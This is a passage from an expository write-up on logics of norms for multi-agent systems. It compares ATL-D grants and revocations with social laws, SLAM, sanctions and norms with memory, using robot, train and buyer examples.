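Galimullin and colleagues use both operators to get the tank to Bob without exposing it to heat on the way. If they only revoked *left* from r1, the tank would be stuck in the salon, so they first grant *right* to r2 everywhere. All four combinations of moves are then possible, and from any state the robots can together have the tank in Bob's room at the next step. The robots both go right from the salon, both go left from the balcony, and push in opposite directions if the tank is already with Bob.

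The robots could still go left from the salon onto the balcony. So the second update revokes *left* from r1 wherever the tank is not in Bob's room. The result is the following formula, which is true in the salon:

[⊤ : *right* → {r2}]⁺ [¬*atBob* : *left* → {r1}]⁻ ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ *atBob* R ¬*warm*

After both updates, whatever the robots do, the tank stays out of the heat at least until it reaches Bob. These are the moves that remain:

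| Tank is in | r1 can go | r2 can go | Possible next places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salon | right | left or right | Salon, Bob's room |
| Bob's room | left or right | left or right | Salon, Bob's room, balcony |
| Balcony | right | left or right | Balcony, salon |

The updates also change which robot has power over the delivery, as one can work out from the transitions. The next table shows what is true when the tank is in the salon:

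| Claim | Original model | After the grant | After both updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together, the robots can get the tank to Bob in one step | no | yes | yes |
| r1 alone can get the tank to Bob eventually | yes | no | no |
| r2 alone can get the tank to Bob eventually | no | no | yes |
| r2 alone can keep the tank off the balcony forever | no | yes | yes |
| The tank cannot reach the balcony before Bob, whatever the robots do | no | no | yes |

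In the original model, r1 can deliver the tank alone because r2 can only go left. Once r2 can go either way, it can always push against r1, so r1 can no longer deliver the tank alone, although r1 has lost no action. The revocation then leaves r1 able to go only right in the salon, so r2 can complete the delivery by going right as well. Thus r2 gains the power to deliver the tank from a restriction on r1, just as the westbound train gains a power when the law forbids the eastbound train to move.

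The revocation is stricter than it needs to be. It also stops r1 from going left on the balcony, where that move would take the tank straight to Bob. If the designer revoked *left* only in the salon, with the condition ¬*atBob* ∧ ¬*warm*, the goal formula would still be true in the salon, and a tank on the balcony could reach Bob in one step instead of two.

Even this narrower revocation does not quite match the rule that the tank must not go onto the balcony before it has reached Bob. Once the tank has reached Bob and the robots have brought it back to the salon, the rule no longer applies, but r1 still cannot go left because the revocation's condition depends only on where the tank is now.

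The example also shows why the language includes the release operator R. A choice between two simpler claims, that the tank never gets warm or that it stays out of the heat until it reaches Bob, cannot replace it. After both updates, every path the robots might take satisfies at least one of these claims, but neither claim holds on all paths. The robots could deliver the tank and later take it onto the balcony, which violates the "never" claim. They could also leave it in the salon forever, so that it never reaches Bob and the "until" claim fails.

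For the empty coalition, one can replace release (R) with a denial that all the agents together could bring about a violation. But the original version of ATL, which had only "next", "always" and "until", cannot express release for coalitions in general, as Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby (2008) prove in *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL*. Galimullin and colleagues therefore start from the stronger version, which includes R.

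### Why neither operator can replace the other

New operators do not always make a logic more expressive, since it may be possible to rewrite every formula that contains them as one that doesn't. In *The Dynamic Turn in Strategy Logics*, Galimullin and colleagues point out that in dynamic epistemic logic, which studies how information changes what agents know, only some ways of updating a model's transitions add expressive power.

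Two formulas are equivalent if they are true in exactly the same states of all models. One logic is at least as expressive as another if it has an equivalent for each of the other's formulas. To prove that a formula has no equivalent in a given logic, it is enough to find two models that the formula distinguishes but no formula of that logic does.

Galimullin and colleagues apply this method to two fragments of ATL-D. ATL-D⁺ has grants but no revocations, and ATL-D⁻ has revocations but no grants. Both keep the formula has(a, α). The proofs need only one agent, a, and four very small models, in which p is true in state v and false in state w:

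| Model | States | Effect of α | Effect of β | Agent has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | v | stays in v | stays in v | α |
| G2 | v and w | stays put | moves to the other state | α |
| G3 | v and w | stays put | moves to the other state | α and β |
| G4 | v and w | moves to the other state | stays put | α and β |

**Grants.** The formula

[⊤ : β → {a}]⁺ ⟨⟨{a}⟩⟩X ¬p

means that if the agent had β everywhere, it could make p false at the next step. It is false in state v of G1, where there is no other state to go to. It is true in state v of G2, where β leads to w.

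No formula of ATL-D⁻ distinguishes these two situations. In both models the agent has α and lacks β in every state, so formulas of the form has(a, …) have the same truth value. Revocations have no effect, because α is the agent's only action and every agent must keep at least one. Since α never changes the state, the only path from v remains in v forever. The formula with the grant therefore has no equivalent in ATL-D⁻, or in ATL, which is part of ATL-D⁻.

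In the published proof, Galimullin and colleagues mistakenly let the agent in G1 have β as well as α. This works for the comparison with ATL, but the ATL-D⁻ formula has(a, β) would then be true in G1 and false in G2. Making β unavailable in G1, as in the table above, repairs the proof, so the theorem still holds.

G1 and G2 differ only in a transition that the agent cannot use yet. An engineer who examined everything the agent can do now, and every way of restricting it further, would find no difference between them. But after the same upgrade, the agent could leave the p-state in only one of them.

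**Revocations.** The formula

[⊤ : β → {a}]⁻ ⟨⟨{a}⟩⟩X ¬p

means that the agent could still make p false at the next step if it lost β. It is false in state v of G3, where only β leads to w. It is true in state v of G4, where α does.

ATL cannot distinguish G3 from G4 because its formulas do not name actions. In both models, the agent can choose to stay or move. The models are bisimilar. This means roughly that related states have the same labels, and that any coalition can match each of its choices in one model with a choice in the other that leads to related states. Ågotnes and colleagues prove that an ATL formula has the same truth value in related states of bisimilar models.

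Grants do not help to separate G3 from G4 either. The agent already has both actions in every state of both models, so granting either one changes nothing, and has(a, α) and has(a, β) are always true. The formula with the revocation therefore has no equivalent in ATL-D⁺.

Two systems that give the agent exactly the same powers can therefore respond differently to the same ban. In G3, a ban on β keeps the agent in the same state forever, but in G4 it forces the agent to change state at every step. To predict what a ban will do, a designer of norms needs to know what each action does, not only which outcomes the agent can bring about.

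It follows that ATL-D⁺ and ATL-D⁻ are each strictly more expressive than ATL, that each can express something the other cannot, and that the full logic ATL-D is strictly more expressive than both. Adding the formula has(a, α) to ATL would already make it more expressive, because ATL cannot detect an extra action that does nothing new. But both fragments contain this formula and still differ in what they can express, so grants and revocations each add expressive power beyond it.

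These theorems concern formulas that must work in every model. For a single finite system, an analyst can still build the updated model and check an ordinary ATL formula there, as van der Hoek and colleagues do with S † β. But ATL lacks a formula that can be checked in the original model and gives the right answer for every system to which a designer might apply the same update.

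## Translating social laws into revocations

A behavioural constraint and a revocation both take actions away from agents, but a constraint lists the affected states, while a revocation applies wherever its condition is true. Galimullin and colleagues prove theorems that connect revocations to social laws that list states (Theorem 3) and to social laws that use conditions (Theorem 4).

### States that no condition separates

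Suppose a warehouse has a hall and two charging bays. From the hall, robot r can go *left* to bay 1 or *right* to bay 2. In either bay it can *stay*, or *leave* for the hall. An action the robot lacks in a given place would do nothing there. The label *charging* is true in both bays and false in the hall.

The manager wants to keep bay 2 free for short visits, so a behavioural constraint forbids *stay* only in bay 2. A robot in bay 1 can charge forever, but a robot in bay 2 has to leave at the next step. The formula ⟨⟨{r}⟩⟩G *charging* is therefore true in bay 1 and false in bay 2.

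No ATL-D update has this effect. The bays have the same label and the same actions, and each action has matching results in both. The robot enters them by different actions, but this makes no difference because a formula's truth at a state depends only on that state and what can follow it. The same conditions therefore hold in both bays, so any update changes both in the same way, and they still satisfy the same formulas afterwards. For instance, if the manager revoked *stay* under the condition *charging*, the robot could not stay in either bay.

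Galimullin and colleagues leave open whether a law should be able to treat such states differently. The answer seems to depend on what the model omits. If bay 2 is next to a fire door, the manager has a good reason to keep it clear, but the model has no label for that reason. If the bays really are alike, choosing bay 2 is arbitrary, though keeping one of them free may still be useful.

### A label for every state

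The repair is to give every state a name that formulas can use. Galimullin and colleagues write the behavioural constraint as η and let it list states for each pair of an action and an agent, since agents in their models can share actions. For a social law (φ, η) and a finite model G, the translation has three steps:

1. Add a new label p_v for each state v, which is true only in v and does not occur in the goal φ. Call the resulting model G⁺.
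2. For each state v in which η forbids agent a to perform action α, write the clause p_v : α → {a}.
3. Put all these clauses into one revocation, [π_η]⁻.

Theorem 3 states that, for any goal φ in ATL,

G † η, v ⊨ ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G φ if and only if G⁺, v ⊨ [π_η]⁻ ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G φ

The left side is the definition of an effective law, with v as the initial state. So the law is effective in the original model exactly when the formula with the revocation is true in the labelled model. In the warehouse, the revocation has one clause, p_bay2 : *stay* → {r}.

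The theorem holds because both operations leave each agent with the same actions in each state. The new labels let the revocation target exactly the states on the list. A revocation fails when it would take an agent's last action, but this cannot happen here because η has to leave every agent an action. G † η removes the forbidden transitions, while ATL-D keeps them but disables them. Agents cannot use them in either model, so the possible paths are the same. The new labels do not affect the goal because it does not contain them.

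This also removes the ordering problems that revocations have in general. A designer could apply the clauses of π_η one at a time, in any order, and get the same result, because no clause can revoke an agent's last action and no update changes the labels on which the conditions depend.

The definitions also give a translation in the other direction. Given a model and a revocation, one can list the actions each agent actually loses in each state, and this list is a behavioural constraint. It obeys the at-least-one-action rule because the revocation does. For a single finite model with a label for every state, behavioural constraints and revocations can therefore remove exactly the same actions.

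The repair stops the update from carrying over to other models. In a second warehouse, p_bay2 may not be true in any state. The revocation then removes nothing, and the manager gets no warning. To use the law there, somebody has to decide which state corresponds to bay 2 and label it by hand.

Theorem 3 is therefore weaker than a claim that two formulas are equivalent, since equivalent formulas agree in all models. The translation applies to a law together with the model it was written for.

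### The trains need no extra labels

In the two-train example, the first constraint (β1) forbids the eastbound train to move in WW and WT, and the westbound train to move in TW. By Theorem 3, one could add nine labels and write three clauses.

However, the nine states already differ in their labels. In the list that Atkinson and Bench-Capon give, each state has one label for the position of each train, and no two states have the same pair. A designer can therefore describe any state, or any set of states, with the existing labels. The first constraint needs only two clauses:

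[*eastWaiting* ∧ ¬*westAway* : *moveEast* → {east}, *eastIn* ∧ *westWaiting* : *moveWest* → {west}]⁻ ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬*crash*

This formula is true when both trains start away from the tunnel. The first clause covers two of the forbidden cases, because a westbound train that is not away must be waiting or in the tunnel. ATL-D requires a result for every joint action, even after a crash, when the trains have no moves. The designer can fill in any result for these actions, since a revocation never enables a disabled transition.

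Conditions can also be much shorter than lists. Bench-Capon, in *Transition Systems for Designing and Reasoning about Norms*, discusses the same trains and argues that writing norms state by state is feasible only if there are few states. He prefers a rule with exceptions, as in legislation. Under his rule, a train must move, except that a waiting eastbound train must idle unless the westbound train is away.

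To express an obligation by deletion, one has to remove every alternative. Here each train has only one alternative, so three clauses are enough:

- ⊤ : *idle* → {west}
- ¬*eastWaiting* ∨ *westAway* : *idle* → {east}
- *eastWaiting* ∧ ¬*westAway* : *moveEast* → {east}

If all three are part of one revocation, each train has exactly one action left in every state, and no state without a crash can lead to one. A behavioural constraint with the same effect needs 16 entries, one for each train in each of the eight states without a crash. It must also leave out the crash state, where both trains can only idle. The revocation needs no such exception, because it has no effect on an agent that would lose its only action.

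The difference grows as the model gets larger. Bench-Capon notes that "away" may stand for many places along the track. If there are ten instead of one, each train has 12 possible positions and the system has 144 states. The list grows to 286 entries, but the same three clauses still prevent a crash. With the labels of Theorem 3, the designer would have to rewrite the revocation for the larger model.

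The longer track also shows that a condition can separate states with the same labels. All ten places have the label *eastAway* when the eastbound train is there. But only at the last of them can this train be waiting at the tunnel one step later, so the condition

*eastAway* ∧ ⟨⟨{east}⟩⟩X *eastWaiting*

picks out that place. A designer could use it to slow the train down before it reaches the tunnel. New labels are needed only if a law is supposed to treat two states differently even though no formula separates them.

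Bench-Capon also recommends framing norms so that those subject to them can tell whether they are complying. A driver may be able to see whether the other train is away, but a label such as p_v may not correspond to anything observable.

### SLAM

Galimullin and Kuijer's formal language is SLAM, short for "social laws on ATL-style models". Its basic laws, called atomic laws, assign conditions to pairs of an agent and an action. If an atomic law ζ sets ζ(a, α) = φ, agent a may perform α only in states where φ is true. If ζ assigns no condition to a pair, the agent may always perform the action.

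The first train constraint becomes an atomic law with two conditions:

- ζ(east, *moveEast*) = ¬*eastWaiting* ∨ *westAway*
- ζ(west, *moveWest*) = ¬(*eastIn* ∧ *westWaiting*)

Idling has no condition, so it is always allowed.

SLAM has two ways of using a law N in a formula. [N]φ means that φ is true once the agents are restricted to the actions that N allows. ⟨⟨N : A⟩⟩X φ means that coalition A can make φ true at the next step if all agents follow N during that step. φ is then evaluated in the original model, where N no longer applies.

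Suppose both trains are waiting and N is the law above. Compare these two formulas:

- ⟨⟨N : ∅⟩⟩X ⟨⟨{east, west}⟩⟩X *crash*
- [N] ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X ⟨⟨{east, west}⟩⟩X *crash* (here ⟨⟨…⟩⟩ has its ordinary ATL meaning)

The upper formula is true. The eastbound train must idle during the first step, so it is still waiting afterwards, while the westbound train is either waiting or in the tunnel. Without the law, the trains could crash at the next step. The lower formula is false because the law stays in force.

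SLAM formulas can distinguish some states that ATL formulas cannot. For example, the effects of α and β in model G3 are swapped in model G4. A SLAM formula can distinguish the two models because a law that forbids β keeps the agent where it is in G3 but not in G4.

Galimullin and Kuijer define exactly which states their formulas can separate. They say an agent has a meaningful choice if, for some fixed actions of the others, two of its actions lead to states that differ in a way the logic can detect. Two matching states must have the same labels and the same actions for every agent with a meaningful choice. If these agents take the same actions in both states, the resulting states must also match, whatever the other agents do. In finite models, matching states satisfy the same formulas, and some formula separates any two states that do not match. Its length is at most polynomial in the size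 of the models, counting repeated parts only once.

The names of actions that make no difference do not matter in SLAM. For example, if a robot can only *idle* in one state and only *wait* in another, and both actions do nothing, the states may match. But the ATL-D formula has(r, *idle*) distinguishes them.

### Atomic laws as revocations

An atomic law states where an action is allowed, and a revocation states where an agent loses it. To translate one into the other, Galimullin and colleagues negate the condition. For every pair with a condition ζ(a, α) = φ, they add the clause ¬φ : α → {a} to a revocation [π_ζ]⁻. For the trains, this produces the two clauses given earlier. Theorem 4 then states that, for any goal φ in ATL,

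G, v ⊨ [ζ]φ if and only if G, v ⊨ [π_ζ]⁻ φ

Unlike Theorem 3, this needs no extra labels. Both sides refer to the same model, and π_ζ depends only on the law, so one translation works for every model.

If an atomic law forbids everything an agent can do in some state, Galimullin and Kuijer treat the law as inapplicable to that agent in that state, so the agent keeps all its actions. ATL-D applies the same rule to revocations. The theorem would fail if one of the two logics removed some of the actions and the other removed none.

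Theorem 4 covers only atomic laws, and only goals in ATL. SLAM can also express goals that refer to further laws, including laws that apply for only one step. These one-step laws have no direct counterpart in this translation, because an ATL-D update stays in force throughout the formula it covers.

### Laws built from other laws

SLAM has four ways of building a new law from existing ones:

- **Negation** allows an action if and only if the original law disallows it.
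- The **sum** N₁ + N₂ allows an action if at least one of the two laws allows it.
- The **product** N₁ × N₂ allows an action if both laws allow it.
- The **composition** N₁ ∘ N₂ applies N₁ first and then applies N₂ to the resulting model.

None of these gives an agent an action it lacked before. If negation or product would leave an agent with no action in some state, the agent keeps all the actions it had there.

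The product and composition of two laws can differ. Suppose an agent has only the actions α and β, and one law forbids α while another forbids β. Their product would leave the agent with no actions, so the agent keeps both. Under composition, the first law takes effect, but the second does not apply because it would remove the agent's last action. The results can also differ when the condition of N₂ is about what agents can achieve, since N₁ may already have changed that.

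The definitions imply that a product can have a different effect from a revocation that contains the prohibitions of both laws, even though the two look alike. Suppose again that an agent has only the actions α and β. Law 1 forbids both, and law 2 forbids only α.

| What the designer applies | What the agent has afterwards |
|---|---|
| Law 1 | α and β |
| Law 2 | β |
| Sum of the two laws | α and β |
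| Product of the two laws | β |
| Composition, in either order | β |
| One revocation with all the prohibitions | α and β |

SLAM evaluates each law separately before forming their product. Law 1 forbids both α and β, so it is inapplicable and leaves both. Law 2 leaves only β, so β is the only action available under both laws. ATL-D instead collects all the prohibitions before testing whether the agent would keep an action. Together the prohibitions cover both α and β, so the revocation fails and the agent keeps both.

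This would matter if the laws came from different authorities. Suppose a building manager mistakenly forbids a robot everything it can do in some room, and a safety officer forbids it one dangerous action there. With SLAM's product, the safety officer's ban still works, but if an engineer merges both lists of forbidden actions into one revocation, the manager's mistake cancels the ban.

ATL-D can still reproduce the product, though this requires a more complicated revocation. Let π₁ and π₂ be the translations of two atomic laws. For every agent a and every action α, write the clause

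¬([π₁]⁻ has(a, α) ∧ [π₂]⁻ has(a, α)) : α → {a}

and put all these clauses into one revocation. The condition tests whether the agent would still have α after each law on its own. Since ATL-D evaluates all conditions in the old model, neither test changes anything. The agent then loses every action that at least one of the laws would remove. In the example, it loses α because of law 2 but keeps β, since each law on its own would leave β. If no action survives both tests, the revocation fails and the agent keeps everything, as SLAM's definition requires.

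The other combinations have similar translations:

- For a sum, replace ∧ with ∨, so that the agent loses an action only if both laws would remove it.
- For the negation of the first law, use the condition [π₁]⁻ has(a, α), so that the agent loses the actions that the law would leave.
- For a composition, write the two revocations one after the other, as [π₁]⁻[π₂]⁻.

The same steps can be repeated for laws with several layers. Theorem 4 doesn't cover this, but it follows directly from the definitions of the two logics. However, the formulas quickly become long. With two agents and three actions, a product needs six clauses, each containing both original revocations. Another product built on this one would copy all six clauses into each of its own.

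### Equal effects on goals

Both theorems show that the same ATL goals hold whether actions are deleted by a social law or revoked in ATL-D. An analyst can therefore study a law from the older literature in ATL-D, for example by adding a grant and checking whether the law still works. Such translations are useful in practice because lists of states remain in use. *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026), for instance, relies on the operation S † η in its proofs.

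A revocation and a prohibition may differ in meaning even when they have the same effects. ATL goals can express whether an action is legal only if someone adds labels for this, as van der Hoek and colleagues do, and an ATL-D update leaves all labels unchanged. The formula closest to a prohibition, ¬has(a, α), is also true of an agent that never had the action. Bench-Capon regards deletion as a reasonable model of a norm that everybody follows, and as a convenient way to test what the norm would achieve. The theorems support this use, whether or not agents could break the norm in practice.

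They also connect only revocations to social laws. A SLAM law that allows an action only leaves it with agents that already have it, whereas a grant can give it to agents that do not. Bench-Capon mentions a design in which agents start with no actions and receive only the permitted ones. ATL-D could approximate this by starting agents with an idle action and granting the rest. But Bench-Capon considers the approach unrealistic for open systems, where other people design the agents and the institution does not control what the agents can do.

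Galimullin and colleagues conclude only that revocations capture "some key intuitions" from research on norms, and they leave a full comparison with logics for normative systems to future work. Galimullin and Kuijer would like to find laws that achieve a goal in every model, which would require conditions that do not depend on the names of particular states. They also suggest conditions that refer to the past, so that a law could keep the oxygen tank off the balcony only until the tank has first reached Bob.

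## Norms that can be broken, carry sanctions or depend on the past

A revocation and a social law have the same effects when everybody complies. The main objection to treating revocations as norms is that agents can't take a revoked action, whereas they often break norms, and many norms specify what happens when they do. For example, a buyer who ought to pay by Friday may pay on Monday and owe a late fee. If a designer revokes the option of paying late, the model contains no late payments, so the fee can never apply.

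*Normative Systems* quotes an early statement of the view behind this objection. In 1993, Jones and Sergot proposed that law, computer systems and many other organisations are similar enough, at the right level of abstraction, for one theory of norms to cover them all. They held that a specification needs a logic of obligation whenever it has to distinguish what ought to be the case from what is the case.

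### Duties that arise from a violation

In 1963, the philosopher Roderick Chisholm drew attention to duties that apply only because somebody has neglected another duty. Philosophers call them contrary-to-duty duties. His example has four sentences:

- A man ought to go and help his neighbours.
- If he goes, he ought to tell them that he is coming.
- If he does not go, he ought not to tell them that he is coming.
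- He does not go.

The sentences are consistent and none follows from the others, but the standard logic of obligation cannot represent them with both properties intact.

Deletion has a simpler problem with the example. Suppose a designer implements the duty to help by revoking the action of staying at home. A further revocation could stop the man from announcing a visit after he has stayed at home, but no path leads to a state where he has stayed at home. The duty not to mislead the neighbours therefore makes no difference to what happens. The unreachable states are still in the model, so an analyst can start from one of them and check what the man can do there, but nothing in the model explains how he got there.

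*Modeling Normative Multi-Agent Systems from a Kelsenian Perspective* (2017) describes a logic for fault-tolerant systems in which contrary-to-duty norms help a system recover from an undesirable state. The norms have different levels, and the system tolerates violations only at some of them. A designer could similarly revoke only the actions whose consequences nobody could repair, and attach follow-up duties to the rest. Solda, Cabalar and colleagues (2025) combine a logic of obligation with a temporal logic, in a form that lets existing software reason about norms over time.

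### Keeping the forbidden transitions

One alternative to deletion is to leave the forbidden transitions in the model and ignore them only when evaluating claims about what the law requires. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), in *On the Logic of Normative Systems*, do this in Normative Temporal Logic. They start from CTL, an older temporal logic whose operators mean "on all paths" and "on some path", and replace these with operators that refer to a particular law n:

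- Oₙ ("obligatory under n"): what follows holds on all paths that comply with n.
- Pₙ ("permitted under n"): what follows holds on some path that complies with n.

A law here is a set of forbidden transitions. For the two trains, let law 1 consist of the six transitions that the constraint β1 deletes, and let law 0 forbid nothing. When both trains are away from the tunnel, this formula is true:

O₁G ¬*crash* ∧ P₀F *crash*

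It means that the trains never crash if they comply, but could physically crash. In the system S † β1, which lacks the transitions, only the claim about compliance would be true.

ATL-D can express the same contrast, because an update covers only the formula that directly follows it. An analyst can put "the trains never crash" after the revocation and "the trains can crash" outside it. ATL-D can even describe a violation followed by compliance. Suppose both trains are waiting, and write [π₁]⁻ for the revocation that implements β1. Then this formula is true:

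⟨⟨{east, west}⟩⟩X (*eastIn* ∧ [π₁]⁻ ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬*crash*)

The eastbound train enters the tunnel out of turn while the westbound train waits. If both trains comply from then on, they never crash. The formula works because the revocation takes effect only after the forbidden step. But the analyst has to decide where in the formula the violation happens, whereas in Normative Temporal Logic the forbidden transitions remain available at every point.

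"Obligatory" also covers more in this logic than in ordinary speech. Anything that holds on all paths holds on all compliant paths, so whatever is unavoidable counts as obligatory. After a crash, for example, the trains can only stand still, so the formula O₁G *crash* is true, which means that staying crashed is obligatory.

### When only some agents comply

An agent may break a law because the message announcing it did not arrive, because the agent profits from breaking it, or because the agent is a computer virus. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2009), in *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*, point out that designers cannot always find rules that agents have an interest in following, and that penalties do not always help, because violations can be hard to detect and fines hard to collect across national borders. They therefore ask how many agents, and which ones,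 have to comply for a law to work.

In their models, each transition belongs to the one agent that causes it. To describe a system in which only coalition C complies, they delete only the forbidden transitions that belong to members of C. They call C sufficient if the law achieves its goal whenever all members of C comply, whether or not other agents do.

Their example is a computer room at a conference, with one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Four agents take turns to pick up or release equipment:

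| Agent | Needs at the same time |
|---|---|
| a | printer and PC |
| b | printer and scanner |
| c | scanner and PC |
| d | scanner |

Once an agent holds everything it needs, the law requires it to release all of it at its next turn. The goal is that every agent keeps getting what it needs. Both a and b must comply, because either could otherwise keep the printer forever and leave the other without it. Their compliance alone is not sufficient, because c and d could keep both scanners and leave b without one. Compliance by {a, b, c} or by {a, b, d} is sufficient.

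To test whether C is sufficient, one may have to check every larger coalition as well as C alone. Suppose the goal is that b might go without its equipment forever. This holds if only b complies, since a can keep the printer, but it fails if a and c comply as well. Ågotnes and colleagues prove that testing sufficiency is co-NP-complete. The class co-NP contains the problems for which one can check a "no" answer in polynomial time, given the right evidence. Here the evidence is a larger coalition whose compliance makes the goal fail. If the goal is a universal formula, such as the absence of crashes, checking C alone is enough, because further compliance only deletes more paths.

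ATL-D can model partial compliance in the same way, since a revocation names the agents that lose an action. A designer revokes the forbidden actions only from the compliant agents. β1 fails if either train ignores it, because that train can then drive into an occupied tunnel. But the law that makes only the westbound train give way prevents crashes whatever the eastbound train does.

This method divides agents into those that always comply and those that can break the law at any time, with no separate model for an agent that breaks it once a year. The division is cautious enough for safety, because every path with an occasional breach is also a path of the model in which that agent keeps all its actions. If no crash is possible in that model, none is possible with rare breaches. However, a law that prevents crashes despite one breach but not despite ten fails this test, and the model does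 not show why.

### Compliance as a choice

An agent may also decide whether to comply by comparing what it would gain either way. In *Normative System Games* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2007), each agent has a ranked list of goals and values a system by the highest-ranked goal that the system guarantees. Before the system starts, every agent chooses whether to comply with a proposed law.

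In the main example, two agents want a resource that only one can hold at a time. Whoever holds it can keep it or give it away. Without a law, each agent is guaranteed only goal 4 on its list of goals, which is that getting the resource later always remains possible. Suppose a law forbids either agent to keep the resource for two steps in a row. If both comply, they alternate, and each is sure to get the resource again and again, which is goal 6. If only agent 1 complies, it stays at goal 4, while agent 2 reaches goal 7 because it is sure to get the resource again and can also keep it forever.

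The table shows how many places each agent rises in its list, with agent 1's gain first:

| | Agent 2 complies | Agent 2 does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 complies** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent 1 does not comply** | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both agents would rather have the law than no law, but if one complies, the other does better by not complying. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. Full compliance, the outcome the designer wants, is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, but the other three outcomes are.

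Revoking the action hides this problem because it corresponds to the cell in which both agents comply. An analyst could use ATL-D to work out every cell by revoking the action from both agents, from one or from neither, and checking each goal. But the logic would still not model the decision whether to comply. A designer who cannot physically remove the action would have to look for a law that agents have no reason to break. Ågotnes and colleagues prove that deciding whether a system has a law under which full compliance is a Nash equilibrium is NP-complete, even for two agents.

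### Deadlines and fines

Another way to make compliance worthwhile is to punish violations. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2013), in *Reasoning about Normative Update*, give a formal account of norms with sanctions. They separate the norms from the model of the physical environment, partly because norms change more often than what agents are physically able to do. A norm has four parts:

- a **condition**, which brings the norm into effect when it becomes true;
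- an **obligation** to make something true, or a **prohibition** on making it true;
- a **deadline**, which is also a condition on states, such as "the due date has arrived";
- a **sanction**, which is a label that becomes true in the state where an agent violates the norm.

Once the norm takes effect, it remains in force until the agent obeys or violates it, even if its condition becomes false. An agent violates an obligation if the deadline arrives before they fulfill it, and a prohibition if the forbidden thing happens before the deadline. In systems with several agents, the norm also specifies which agent it applies to.

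To see how this works, consider a buyer who has an account with a shop:

| State | What the buyer can do |
|---|---|
| Shop | order (leads to Delivery) or wait (leads to Due date) |
| Delivery | pay (leads to Paid) or wait (leads to Due date) |
| Due date | pay (leads to Paid) or wait (leads to Shop) |
| Paid | wait (leads to Shop) |

Each state has a label of its own: *shop*, *delivered*, *due* and *paid*. The seller wants to charge for late payment and to charge more if the buyer starts a new round without having paid. Two norms do this. (O stands for an obligation on the buyer.)

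- Late-fee norm: (*delivered*, O(*paid*), *due*, *lateFee*)
- Default norm: (*delivered*, O(*paid*), *shop*, *defaultFee*)

These are the consequences of the different routes:

| Route | Late fee | Default fee |
|---|---|---|
| Shop, Due date, Shop | no | no |
| Shop, Delivery, Paid, Shop | no | no |
| Shop, Delivery, Due date, Paid, Shop | yes | no |
| Shop, Delivery, Due date, Shop | yes | yes |

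A buyer who reaches the due date owes a late fee only if there was a delivery beforehand. The state is the same in both cases, so its labels alone cannot settle whether the buyer has violated the norm. Alechina and colleagues therefore unfold the model into a tree of all possible histories and attach the sanctions there. (Their printed definition of a violation contains a slip: it evaluates the clause about the past at the moment of violation, where it cannot be true. Evaluating it one step earlier gives the rule that they describe in words.)

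The default norm works much like a contrary-to-duty obligation, since it gives a late buyer a reason to pay. But it applies from delivery, rather than being triggered by the buyer's lateness. A norm that applied only if the buyer had incurred a late fee would be closer to Chisholm's case. Alechina and colleagues do not allow such a norm, because their conditions can refer only to the physical environment and not to sanctions.

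The logic for these models can limit the sanctions on a path. E≤Z means that on some path the agent incurs no more than the sanctions listed in Z. After a delivery, the formula E≤0 G ¬*paid* is false, because a buyer who never pays incurs a fee. If Z contains one late fee and one default fee, E≤Z G ¬*paid* is true, because the buyer can incur both fees and never order again. The seller can compute the price of keeping the goods without paying for them. Whether this price deters the buyer depends on what the buyer can afford and how much the goods are worth. For coalitions, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ replaces E, and the members need strategies that keep their sanctions within Z whatever the others do.

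Regimentation is a special case in this framework. One sanction label is reserved for violations that must never happen, and every path on which it occurs is removed from the tree. If the seller regiments the late-fee norm, a buyer in the state Delivery can only pay. The ATL-D revocation [*delivered* : *wait* → {buyer}]⁻ has the same effect.

But suppose the seller regiments only the default norm, so that buyers can pay late but cannot avoid paying. A buyer who has received a delivery must pay at the due date, but a buyer who has ordered nothing may still wait. No revocation in this model can produce this difference, because both buyers are in the same state, so revoking *wait* at the due date would also force the buyer who owes nothing to pay.

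The modeller can solve this problem by splitting the due date into two states, one for buyers who owe money and one for those who do not, so that a revocation can apply to the debtors alone. If the modeller also adds *lateFee* as an ordinary label of the debtors' state, plain ATL can express whether a buyer can avoid the fee. However, an ATL-D update cannot introduce the fee, because it leaves states and labels unchanged. Some other logics have updates that can. For instance, *Changing the Rules of the Game* (2025) includes an update that adds a state labelled *fine* and redirects transitions to it.

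Alechina and colleagues show that checking a formula after such a normative update is PSPACE-complete for a single agent. For several agents, they give the same upper bound with a brief proof. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the input, however long it takes. It contains all of NP and, most researchers believe, much harder problems too.

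The hardness proof shows that the difficulty comes from norms serving as the model's memory. In the proof's model, the agent first chooses a truth value for each variable of a logical formula and later has to use those values. The states do not record the choices, so the agent could choose "true" and later act as if it had chosen "false". Norms forbid this, so an agent that avoids all sanctions has to stay consistent. With n variables, the memory can be in 2ⁿ different conditions, although the list of norms is short.

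### Norms with memory

A norm can depend on the past even if nobody can break it. In *Normative Multiagent Systems*, Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016) call a law static if it always forbids the same actions in the same state. They show that there are goals that no static law can achieve.

In their proof, one producer makes one item at a time, and two consumers repeatedly request it. The goal is that every request eventually succeeds. When both consumers are waiting, a static law has three options:

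- If it forbids the producer to serve consumer 1, consumer 1 may wait forever.
- If it forbids the producer to serve consumer 2, consumer 2 may wait forever.
- If it forbids neither, the producer may always serve the same consumer.

The obvious solution is to take turns, which requires a record of whose turn it is. Huang and colleagues therefore give the law states of its own, which they call normative states. What the law forbids depends on both the system's state and the normative state, which changes as the system runs. In the example, the normative state is the number of the consumer whose turn it is, and the producer may not leave that consumer out.

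*Automatic Synthesis of Dynamic Norms for Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2022) models such norms as Mealy machines. A Mealy machine has finitely many internal states. At each step it reads an input, produces an output and moves to its next internal state. Here the input is the current state of the system, and the output lists each agent's illegal actions. A norm that forbids an action once p has been true twice needs three internal states, for zero, one and two occurrences of p.

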